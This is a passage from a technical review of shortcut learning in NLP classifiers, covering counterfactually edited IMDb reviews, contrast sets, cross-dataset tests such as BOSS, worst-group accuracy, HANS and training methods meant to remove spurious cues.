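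A test of identity words gave clearer evidence of a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues used simple sentences that express no opinion, such as "I am a black woman". The commercial services always labeled them neutral. BERT always predicted "negative" when the identity word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and "positive" for words like "Asian" and "straight". The identity word therefore decided BERT's label. The test doesn't show whether BERT learned this from SST-2 or from the text used in pretraining.

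### Film reviews rewritten to reverse the sentiment

Templates produce many sentences with little effort, but the sentences are all alike. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead paid people on Mechanical Turk to rewrite real reviews. They took 2,500 IMDb reviews, half positive and half negative, after excluding the longest fifth of the collection. They gave each review to two workers and asked them to reverse its sentiment, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes.

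Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and were paid $0.65 for it. Some replaced adjectives, so that a "thoroughly captivating" thriller became "thoroughly mind numbing". Others put quotation marks around praise to suggest sarcasm, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Kaushik and colleagues read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review. This gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for development and 488 for testing.

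The table shows the accuracy of an SVM, which only counts words, and of BERT:

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
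| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. A revised review keeps most of its words, including some the SVM had linked to the old label, such as "romantic" for positive reviews and "horror" and "minutes" for negative ones. BERT lost only 5 points of accuracy, so it depended much less on such words.

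Combining the original and revised reviews breaks these links. Suppose 100 original reviews contain "horror", 65 of them negative. If no worker changes the word, the 100 revised versions also contain it, and 65 of those are positive. In the combined set, "horror" occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts the label.

The extra training reviews also help, so the fair comparison is between the two training sets of 3,400 reviews. Replacing half of the original reviews with revised ones raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews by 9 points and lowered it on original ones by 1.7 points, or about eight test reviews. One would expect this loss if a few spurious words help the model classify ordinary reviews.

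Kaushik and colleagues also measured how much those words predict by themselves. They deleted the passages that workers had changed from the original training reviews and trained on what remained. The SVM then labelled 57.8% of intact test reviews correctly, and an LSTM 60.2%. BERT scored 49.2%, which is no better than chance. The text that workers considered irrelevant to the sentiment therefore carries some information about the label, but not much. (Some real opinions may also have survived in it, since the workers had no reason to change every one.)

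### Whether rewritten reviews help on new data

In the original study, training on the combined set also improved accuracy on text from other sources. Replacing a training set of 3,400 original reviews with the combined set raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of model and three sources, the combined set gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

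Results for natural language inference were less encouraging. Kaushik and colleagues also collected edited sentence pairs for SNLI. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman trained RoBERTa on 8,300 pairs, about 1,700 of them originals and the rest edits. It did no better on MNLI than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs.

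The model trained with edits made more mistakes on one test than a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which introduces a negation word without changing the meaning. Huang and colleagues also found less variety in the edited data, which had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs.

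Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute such failures to what the workers leave unchanged. The arithmetic that removes the link with "horror" also removes the link with any other unedited word, even a relevant one. If 100 reviews call the dialogue "clumsy", 80 of them negative, and workers reverse each overall verdict but leave this complaint in place, the combined set has "clumsy" in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. A word-counting model then learns to ignore the word, although it is a real criticism.

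Their mathematical version uses a linear model. Suppose a feature averages $\mu$ in positive texts and $-\mu$ in negative ones. If the edits reverse the label but leave the feature alone, it averages $-\mu$ in the edited positive texts. Its average over all the positive texts is then

$$\tfrac12\,\mu+\tfrac12\,(-\mu)=0$$

and the same holds for the negative texts. When the edits change every genuine feature and no spurious one, the model learns exactly the right weights. When they change only some of the genuine features, the others look spurious. Joshi and He prove that, in their simplified setting, the edited data then gives worse results than no edits at all if the changed features make up less than about 77% of the genuine signal (measured by squared strength).

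They tested this on SNLI by sorting the edits into types and training RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 pairs, half originals and half edits. This is the accuracy on three types of edit:

| Trained on | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

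Training on one type of edit improved performance on that type and worsened it on the other two. With the number of pairs fixed, adding more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI. Both results fit the explanation.

Joshi and He also found that the edits had strengthened a known spurious correlation between negation words and contradiction. Pairs with a negation word in the second sentence were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the originals, presumably because adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

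These experiments covered inference and question answering, so they don't overturn the results for sentiment. A worker can turn an entailment into a contradiction by changing one word, but reversing a long review usually means changing many opinions, so the worker edits more of the genuine features. The workers probably still left some unedited. When Kaushik and colleagues compared two revisions of each review, only about a quarter of the positions changed by either worker had been changed by both.

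If the problem is a lack of variety, freer rewriting should help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger changes to texts while reversing their sentiment. Training on the results improved accuracy on texts from both familiar and new sources, and in some settings worked better than training on the human edits.

Joshi and He found that edited inference data helped only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. Kaushik and colleagues tested on text from new sources only with training sets of 3,400 reviews, so the benefit for sentiment might also shrink with more data. According to Joshi and He, Khashabi and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions and found edited examples worthwhile only when they were much cheaper than new ones. Other researchers have estimated that the two cost about the same.

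### Contrast sets

Edited examples can be useful for testing even if they make poor training data. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the people who build a dataset should also edit some of its test examples by hand, usually so that the correct label changes. A contrast set is an original example together with its edited versions. The editors don't see a model's predictions while they work, so they don't target one model's weaknesses.

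A model passes a contrast set only if it labels every text in it correctly. Its consistency is the share of sets that it passes. With one edited version $x'_i$ for each of $N$ originals $x_i$, this is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f(x'_i)=y'_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if both predictions are right and 0 otherwise. A model that never notices the edits would score zero, however accurate it was on the originals.

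Three researchers spent about 70 hours rewriting and checking the IMDb reviews that the Mechanical Turk workers had revised. In one review, they changed the viewer's mood from "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" during the film and from "sick" to "happy" at the end. BERT labelled 93.8% of the 488 original test reviews correctly but only 84.2% of the edited ones, and its consistency was 77.8%.

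These figures imply that BERT gave both versions the same label in about 22% of pairs. The correct labels in each pair are opposites, so giving both versions the same label gets exactly one right. Getting both wrong would require reversing the labels, and the published figures leave room for almost no such pairs. (The figures are inconsistent by about one review, since the two accuracies imply a consistency of at least 78.0%.)

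This could be because BERT relied on something the editors didn't change, such as an actor's name, or because it processed the new wording incorrectly. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can only reveal a model's faults. A high score doesn't prove that the model will handle other edits.

The researchers' edits were apparently harder than the workers'. BERT's accuracy fell by 9.6 points on the researchers' edits, and by 4.9 points on the workers' when Kaushik and colleagues trained it on 19,000 original reviews. IMDb was still among the easier of the ten datasets in the researchers' study. Consistency was below 40% on six of the others.

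### Newer models

These scores all come from models from 2013 to 2020 and are a poor guide to the language models of 2026. Failure rates could differ greatly even between similar models. BERT failed on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", while RoBERTa failed on 7.2%, although both had been trained on SST-2 to classify sentiment. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text, which probably explains part of the difference.

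In more recent studies, Ravuru and Srivastava's edits keep the label the same, and Matton and colleagues' edits change only a person's gender, so neither study shows whether a negation would change a model's prediction. A current language model may well pass CheckList's negation tests, but they have been public since 2020 and could be in its training data, so a reliable test would need new sentences.

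### Whether edited text makes a fair test

A model might fail on edited text because the text is odd or because its new label is wrong. Wrong labels explain little of the drop in model accuracy on the IMDb contrast sets. Gardner and colleagues had researchers who hadn't written the edits label at least 100 original reviews and their edited versions. The researchers' accuracy was 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, and it would have fallen further if many edits had been mislabelled or confusing. Machine-written edits are more of a concern. *CORE* (2022), which describes a system for producing them, calls the human-edited IMDb reviews generally free of noise and its own edits noisier.

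Some template tests are harder to defend. BERT failed on 98.4% of negated neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", but it also failed on 94.6% of plain neutral ones. It failed because SST-2 has no neutral class, and negation had little to do with it. The sentence about the pilot and the Tuesday is grammatical, but few people would write it. A high failure rate on such a template shows that a model can't handle a construction that may hardly ever occur in real reviews.

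The human-edited reviews also differ from ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of BERT's lower accuracy on edited reviews could therefore come from unfamiliar writing. Researchers could test this by having the same people rewrite reviews just as heavily without changing the sentiment. If accuracy fell as much on those, the rewriting itself would explain the drop.

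Odd writing is a bigger problem when models are trained on the edits. An SVM trained on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews, while one trained on the same number of originals scored 80.0% on other originals. The workers often inserted plain words such as "great", "amazing" and "bad", which made the new sentiment easy to detect by counting words. Some of the 9 points that BERT gained on revised reviews may come from learning these habits. The gains on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews are better evidence that the training helped, because nobody had edited those texts.

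## Tests on other datasets and on the groups where models do worst

Edited reviews can read oddly, and a model may fail on them for that reason alone. Two other kinds of test use existing text. Researchers either test a trained model on data from a new source, such as an SST-2 model on IMDb reviews, or divide a test set into groups and look for one where the model does much worse than average.

### From SST-2 to IMDb and back

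Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained ten models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb's film reviews, then did the reverse. They don't say whether they used the phrase-level training set or only the sentences. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models. The LSTM and the convolutional network, an older design that looks at a few neighbouring words at a time, started from ready-made word vectors called word2vec.

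| Model | SST-2 to SST-2 | SST-2 to IMDb | IMDb to IMDb | IMDb to SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6% | 73.9% | 85.9% | 78.3% |
| LSTM | 87.5% | 78.0% | 89.9% | 63.7% |
| Convolutional network | 85.3% | 81.0% | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| Smaller BERT | 91.9% | 87.5% | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| Larger BERT | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 91.0% |

BERT and RoBERTa lost 3 to 5 points of accuracy when trained on either SST-2 or IMDb and tested on the other, while the LSTM lost 26 points going from IMDb to SST-2. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this and other tasks that pretrained networks generalize better to new sources. Most of their results support this, but going from SST-2 to IMDb, the convolutional network lost no more accuracy than the smaller BERT and less than the larger one. BERT was still more accurate on IMDb because it started with a higher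 score on SST-2.

The fall in accuracy also depends on how hard the new test set is, so it is better to compare two models of the same kind, tested on the same reviews but trained on different sources. On IMDb, the bag-of-words model scored 12 points lower when trained on SST-2 than when trained on IMDb, although the SST-2-trained model scored only about 7 points lower on IMDb than on SST-2. For RoBERTa, changing the training source made a difference of only 1.5 points on IMDb. IMDb is apparently an easier test for a bag-of-words model, so the 7-point fall understates how much accuracy the model loses by training on a different source.

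### Other reasons for a fall in accuracy

SST-2 contains short remarks by professional critics, while IMDb contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers that are about twelve times as long. A model trained on SST-2 has seen few examples of a long plot summary followed by a verdict, so it could lose accuracy on IMDb even if it uses no shortcut.

The two datasets also define their labels differently. SST-2's labels come from judges who read only the sentence or phrase, while IMDb's come from the reviewer's own score out of 10. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022) explains that IMDb counts scores of 4 or below as negative and 7 or above as positive, and leaves out reviews in between. This removes many of the lukewarm reviews that would be hardest to classify.

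A shortcut can also work on the new dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that text from a new source is unlikely to contain the same spurious patterns, so testing on it can reveal a model's dependence on them. This is plausible for quirks of one group of annotators. But both datasets consist of film reviews, and if viewers like Spielberg's films as much as critics do, a model can use his name to predict sentiment in both.

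SST-2 also has no neutral class, so if a third of the texts in a new test set are neutral, even a perfect SST-2 classifier can't score above 67%.

In principle, a classifier could signal that a text is neutral by having low confidence in its label. Hendrycks and colleagues tested something similar by giving SST-2 classifiers text that wasn't film criticism, including newsgroup posts and news articles. They set a confidence threshold that rejected 95% of this text, then counted how many SST-2 test sentences it also rejected. Averaged over five sources of outside text, the threshold rejected 33% of the test sentences for the smaller BERT and 88% for the bag-of-words model. BERT's confidence is therefore somewhat informative, but a researcher couldn't rely on it to replace a neutral label.

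### The BOSS benchmark

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that SST-2 and IMDb are too similar to make a demanding test. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five language tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets. The training dataset must be large and varied. To choose the test datasets, they discard candidates that closely resemble the training data. From each remaining kind of text, they then prefer the dataset on which a model fitted to the training data loses the most accuracy.

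To measure similarity, they use a neural network to turn each text into a vector, average the vectors for each dataset and compare the averages on a scale where 100 means identical. SST and IMDb score 84.6. For sentiment, the training source is a set of 30,000 Amazon product reviews with one, three or five stars, which count as negative, neutral and positive. These are the results for a pretrained network called T5:

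| Test set | Similarity to Amazon reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 90.9% |
| IMDb | 36.7 | 92.7% |
| Yelp | 49.2 | 89.3% |
| SST | 33.7 | 75.2% |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.7 | 49.9% |
| DynaSent | 57.3 | 47.4% |

The last three became BOSS's sentiment tests. DynaSent, the benchmark by Potts and colleagues, includes sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier. It resembles the Amazon reviews more than IMDb does, yet T5 was only about half as accurate on it, so unfamiliar subject matter can't be the main reason for the low score. IMDb's score is also high partly because the dataset has only two classes.

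The SST test set in BOSS differs from SST-2 because Yuan and colleagues restored the neutral class and dropped the mildly positive and mildly negative sentences. This leaves 1,067 test sentences, 389 of them neutral. T5 got about 265 of the 1,067 wrong. When Potts and colleagues had new workers check SST's development set, the workers confirmed only 44 of its 229 neutral labels. If the test set is similar, about 314 of its neutral labels would fail the same check, which is more than T5's total errors.

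Yuan and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with instructions and no examples. It scored 77.0% on this version of SST, barely more than T5, which fits the idea that unreliable labels limited both models. On DynaSent, GPT-3.5 scored 74.5%, 27 points more than T5, so most of T5's errors there must have another cause. T5 may have used shortcuts or failed to learn from Amazon reviews how to handle such sentences. It may also have learned a different meaning of "neutral", since a three-star review often mixes praise with complaints, while many neutral sentences express no opinion.

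The selection rule favours datasets on which T5 did badly, so T5's average on them is lower than it would be on randomly chosen sources. This makes BOSS demanding but a poor guide to how much accuracy a model usually loses on a new source. The rule is also badly suited to finding shortcuts. The most informative test for a name shortcut would be a second set of film reviews in which Spielberg's name goes with the negative label, and the rule would probably exclude that set for being too similar.

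### Scoring each group separately

Dividing a test set into groups avoids some of these problems because the texts all come from the same source. In a standard example, which *Navigating Shortcuts* uses throughout, bird photographs show most waterbirds against water and most landbirds against land. A model that relies on the background does well on most pictures but badly on landbirds in front of water.

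Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Each group combines a label $y$ with an attribute $a$, such as the presence of a name. If $n_{y,a}$ is the number of texts in a group, the score is

$$\min_{(y,a)}\;\frac{1}{n_{y,a}}\sum_{i:\;y_i=y,\;a_i=a}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

Take an invented test set of 10,000 film reviews, half of them positive, in which 200 mention Spielberg:

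| Group | Reviews | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, no Spielberg | 4,820 | 4,579 | 95.0% |
| Negative, no Spielberg | 4,980 | 4,731 | 95.0% |
| Positive, Spielberg | 180 | 178 | 98.9% |
| Negative, Spielberg | 20 | 6 | 30.0% |

The overall accuracy is 94.9%, and the worst-group accuracy is 30%. The full table is better evidence of a shortcut than the 30% alone because it shows how accuracy differs between groups. Accuracy is above 95% when the name suggests the right label and far lower when it suggests the wrong one, as one would expect if the model used the name. If negative Spielberg reviews were unusually hard to classify, that would not explain why the positive ones are easier than average.

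Small groups also make the score noisy. With 20 reviews in a group, the margin of error is about 20 points. Taking the minimum biases the result downward, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually below every group's true accuracy. If a model is 90% accurate on each of 16 groups, with 100 texts in each, its lowest measured group accuracy will average about 85%.

### Identity terms in online comments

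CivilComments-WILDS applies this method to detecting toxic comments. It has about 269,000 training comments from a commenting platform, each labeled as toxic or not and annotated for mentions of eight identities, including male and female. Combining the two labels with the eight identities gives 16 groups, which can overlap because a comment may mention several identities.

Koh and colleagues released the benchmark in 2021, and Ravuru and Srivastava ran it again in 2026. With standard training, BERT correctly classified 92.6% of all the test comments but only 59.0% of those in its worst group. RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst group was 55.7%.

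A gap of more than 30 points is too large to be noise, but identity terms may not be the cause. If toxic comments are much rarer than harmless ones, standard training may produce a model that misses many of them whatever identity they mention. Checking this would require comparing toxic comments that mention an identity with toxic comments that don't, but the 16 groups leave out comments that mention no identity.

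Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in this dataset, six of which contain identity terms. They edited the comments to remove one pattern at a time, leaving the others in place. Nine of the ten passed their test for whether BERT uses a pattern, so at least five of the six identity patterns did. This is good evidence that BERT uses identity terms, but not that these terms explain the whole gap.

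### Negation groups in MultiNLI

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues divided MultiNLI (MNLI) into six groups by combining its three labels with whether the second sentence contains a negation word. Negation words tend to appear with the contradiction label, so models are at risk of misclassifying examples that have a negation word but a different label. For example, "The shop shuts on Sundays" entails "The shop is never open on Sundays", despite the "never".

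Joshi and He's model, trained on ordinary data, was right on 63.3% of such pairs. But the training set was small, and sentences with negation may be harder in any case. As with the Spielberg reviews, this result needs to be compared with accuracy on negated pairs that are contradictions. High accuracy on those and low accuracy on the other negated pairs would suggest a shortcut, while low accuracy on both would suggest that the model has trouble with negation in general.

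### HANS and the word-overlap rules

Groups taken from existing data are often too small to study in detail, because the examples that contradict a cue are rare. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested the rule that the second sentence follows from the first if the first contains all its words. They counted 2,158 training examples in MNLI that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could classify them correctly with a separate rule about negation.

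They therefore generated 30,000 new sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates, and called the dataset HANS. It tests for three rules that a model might have learned from MNLI. Under the lexical overlap rule, a sentence entails any sentence made up of its words. Under the subsequence rule, it entails any unbroken stretch of itself, and under the constituent rule, any stretch that forms a complete unit in its parse tree. Each rule gives the right answer for pairs from five of its templates and the wrong answer for pairs from the other five.

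The table gives an example where each rule fails and BERT's accuracy, averaged over the five templates:

| Rule | First sentence | Wrong conclusion | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 100% | 16% |

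This BERT model scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it predicted "entailment" nearly every time. Random guessing would have scored 50% in the last column. The model did best on clauses after words like "if" and "unless", where it was right about half the time. It was never right on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

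HANS sentences are artificial, but people didn't show the same pattern of errors as BERT. Workers on Mechanical Turk were right on 75% of the pairs with entailment and 77% of those without, and three linguists scored 97% on average. The imbalance in BERT's answers therefore can't be explained by the pairs without entailment being more confusing.

BERT was capable of learning the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs from the same templates to MNLI's 392,702 training examples, BERT did very well on HANS and slightly better on MNLI. It may have partly memorised the templates. When they left some templates out of the training data, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences where entailment was the correct answer. The passive examples that remained in training all had the opposite label, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one that linked passive sentences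 to non-entailment.

### The role of contradicting examples

Pretrained models did better on HANS in later experiments. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained each of the following on MNLI five times and averaged the results:

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
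| Smaller BERT | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| Larger BERT | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| Larger RoBERTa | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues argue that pretraining helps models reject the overlap rules by letting them learn more from the few training examples that contradict those rules, rather than by teaching them enough about language to do so without those examples. They counted 727 such examples in MNLI, while the earlier count was 261, presumably because they matched words differently.

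To test their explanation, they sorted the training examples without entailment by word overlap and removed those with the most. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. After they removed 6.4% (apparently of the whole training set, or about 25,000 examples), most of the pretrained models scored close to chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop.

This is strong evidence that the training data determines whether a model adopts the rule, but weaker evidence that a handful of examples is enough, because the 25,000 removed examples far outnumber the 727 and include many pairs with only partial overlap. Removing them also takes away counterexamples to the rule and makes word overlap a more reliable sign of entailment in the remaining data.

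Training length also mattered. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes over the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. BERT needed more than 15 passes to fit the contradicting examples almost perfectly. Stopping when the ordinary score levelled off, as is common, would have left a model that relied more on word overlap. Devlin and colleagues also used three passes for SST-2.

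Yuan and colleagues compared models of different sizes and amounts of training. As accuracy on MNLI rose, accuracy on harder inference datasets often fell at first and then recovered. They suggest that models learn cues like word overlap first and the task itself later. They found no such dip in sentiment classification, where models that did better on Amazon reviews also did better on all three other sources. So there is no sign that T5 improved on Amazon reviews by learning shortcuts that harmed it elsewhere.

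Some patterns need many more contradicting examples than others. Tu and colleagues repeated their comparison on a task where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. In the hard cases, the two questions contain the same words in a different order, and the training data has 247 such pairs with different meanings. Pretraining hardly helped, and the smaller BERT scored 36.1% on the hard cases, below the 40.6% it reached without pretraining. The sentences in these pairs are longer and more complicated than those in HANS. Even after training on nearly 12,000 of the pairs, the models had difficulty reaching 90%, while they quickly reached 100% on HANS with the same number of its examples.

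When a director's name usually appears with one label in SST-2, the contradicting examples are the sentences where it appears with the other. Learning to ignore a name is probably easier than learning to track word order, so a few of these examples might be enough. But many names occur in only one or two sentences, so they may have no contradicting examples.

### Results since 2025

HANS still distinguishes between older pretrained models. With standard training, BERT scored 52.4% and RoBERTa 74.5% in Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments. BERT does better than RoBERTa on CivilComments-WILDS, so a model that relies less on word overlap doesn't necessarily rely less on identity terms. BOSS is also still in use, and *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the benchmarks for testing language models on new sources. SST-2 and IMDb are less useful as a pair because RoBERTa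 had nearly closed the accuracy gap between them by 2020.

A single HANS score can be misleading, though, because it can depend on training length and the random seed. The smaller BERT's 52.4% in 2026 is 10 points below what Tu and colleagues got from the same network with longer training. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses 100 copies of BERT that differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning on MNLI. Their accuracy is about the same on MNLI but varies widely on the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap rule fails.

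Of these tests, HANS gives the strongest evidence about cause, because it targets a specific rule and researchers have changed the training data to see whether the failures change too. Groups in real data can show the pattern that a shortcut would produce, but their texts may also differ in other ways. A drop in accuracy on a new source is the weakest evidence, because almost everything about the text changes at once. For names in SST-2, the equivalent of Tu and colleagues' experiment would be to remove the negative training examples that mention well-liked directors, retrain the model, and count its errors on new negative reviews of their films.

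## Trials of training methods meant to remove shortcuts

Standard training minimises the average loss, so a model that relies on a shortcut can still reach a low loss if few examples contradict it. Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this. Most increase the influence of the examples that contradict a shortcut, which requires a way to find them.

### Group DRO and Just Train Twice

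Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method of a 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training reviews are negative and mention Spielberg. A model that relies on his name has an average loss of 1.2 on those 20 and 0.15 on the rest. Another model ignores the name and has average losses of 0.3 and 0.16. The model with the shortcut has the lower overall average (0.152 against 0.160), so standard training favors it. Group DRO favors the other model because its worst group loss is lower (0.3 against 1.2).

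Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone must already suspect that the name is a shortcut. It also needs a safeguard against memorisation. A network the size of BERT can memorise 20 reviews, which lowers the worst group's training loss without improving predictions on new reviews.

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no group labels for training. It trains one model in the standard way and collects the set $E$ of training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model with a weight λ greater than 1 on those examples:

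$$\sum_{i\notin E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

JTT works if the first model's errors are mostly examples that contradict a shortcut. On SST-2, many of the errors could instead be fragments with doubtful labels, such as "as a fringe feminist conspiracy theorist", and JTT would then give those examples more weight in training.

### Last-layer retraining and product of experts

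Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), assumes that a network that relies on a shortcut has also learned the genuine features but gives them too little weight. It trains the network normally, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer on data with equal-sized groups.

DFR normally needs people to label each example's group. Ravuru and Srivastava instead formed the groups by running UNMASK's patterns on the training set and dividing the examples by label and by whether the pattern was present.

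Product of experts uses a second, weak model that has access only to the suspected cue. During training, it multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x)\;p_{\text{weak}}(y\mid x)$$

The weak model accounts for whatever the cue can explain, and researchers discard it after training.

In a simplified inference task with two labels, the weak model might give "entailment" a probability of 90% for a pair of sentences with heavy word overlap. If the main model is still undecided, their combined prediction is also 90%. As in logistic regression, the update to the main model is proportional to one minus the probability of the right label. The update is therefore 0.1 if the pair is an entailment and 0.9 if it isn't, compared with 0.5 without the weak model. A pair that contradicts the cue has nine times as much influence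 as one that fits it.

The difficulty is limiting the weak model to the cue. If it can also use words like "terrific", the main model will learn less from them. Ravuru and Srivastava gave their weak model only a list of which patterns were present.

### Results on HANS and CivilComments

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these methods on HANS, the test of word-overlap rules, and on worst-group accuracy in CivilComments-WILDS, the dataset of toxic comments. Each figure is a percentage averaged over three training runs:

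| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.41 | 74.48 | 58.97 | 55.66 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | – | – | 71.84 | 72.12 |
| DFR groups, whole network | 56.84 | 76.73 | 67.03 | 71.78 |
| Product of experts | 63.84 | 78.01 | 65.96 | 64.88 |
| Weighted product of experts | 64.99 | 78.56 | 64.66 | 61.81 |
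| SCER | 59.59 | 75.29 | 67.06 | 67.57 |
| JTT | 58.22 | 72.45 | – | – |
| LEACE | 57.34 | 71.57 | 65.41 | 64.55 |

The weighted product of experts also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and pattern. LEACE erases the patterns from the vectors that the network computes. The comparison doesn't include Group DRO, and the nearest method to it is SCER, which combines a loss on the worst group with a penalty on the network's vectors. JTT has no CivilComments result because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the comments in its first round, too few for the second round to work.

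The weighted product of experts raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.58 points, but a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. On pairs where the lexical overlap rule fails, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, with large differences between runs. BERT still followed the other two rules most of the time, as accuracy rose only from 1.4% to 19.3% on pairs where the subsequence rule fails and from 5.3% to 34.7% where the constituent rule fails.

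BERT's baseline may also have been weak. Tu and colleagues got 62.5% with longer standard training, only 2.5 points below the best repaired model here. Ravuru and Srivastava's settings imply about 1,900 updates for BERT, but the learning rate was set to reach its full value only after 2,000 (if both numbers count the same kind of step). RoBERTa with standard training beat every repaired BERT by more than 9 points.

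JTT raised BERT's score by 5.8 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 2. JTT also reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 80.1% to 75.4%, while the product of experts left that accuracy unchanged.

The gains look somewhat better on MNLI's own development set, where the worst group consists of neutral pairs with a negation word. The weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on this group from 62.1% to 73.2%, and SCER raised it to 73.9%. But the group has only 87 pairs, so a gain of 11 points means about ten more pairs classified correctly.

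### Why the ranking reversed

Last-layer retraining was the best method on CivilComments, but on balance it made BERT worse on the inference data. BERT lost 3.4 points on MNLI, and its accuracy on the neutral pairs with negation fell to 37.9%. The weighted product of experts was the best method on HANS but the worst of the six tested on CivilComments.

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to the different shortcuts in the two datasets. Identity terms in CivilComments are all associated with the same label, "toxic", and BERT's vectors already separate toxic from harmless comments fairly well, so a new final layer can correct for the shortcut. In MNLI, overlap, negation and length are each associated with a different label, and a frozen network may not represent who did what to whom clearly enough for any final layer to recover it.

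One result in the table supports this. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the same balanced groups to train the whole network, BERT gained 4.4 points on HANS. The groups therefore contained information that the frozen network couldn't use.

However, some of the gain on CivilComments may have little to do with identity terms. The researchers repeated last-layer retraining with groups based on the ten words with the highest PMI. All ten were insults, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 58.97% to 64.80%, though results varied widely between runs. Balanced groups contain as many toxic comments as harmless ones. If toxic comments are rare in the original data, that alone would make the model catch more of them. Balancing only the labels would show how much of the 12.9-point gain comes from this effect.

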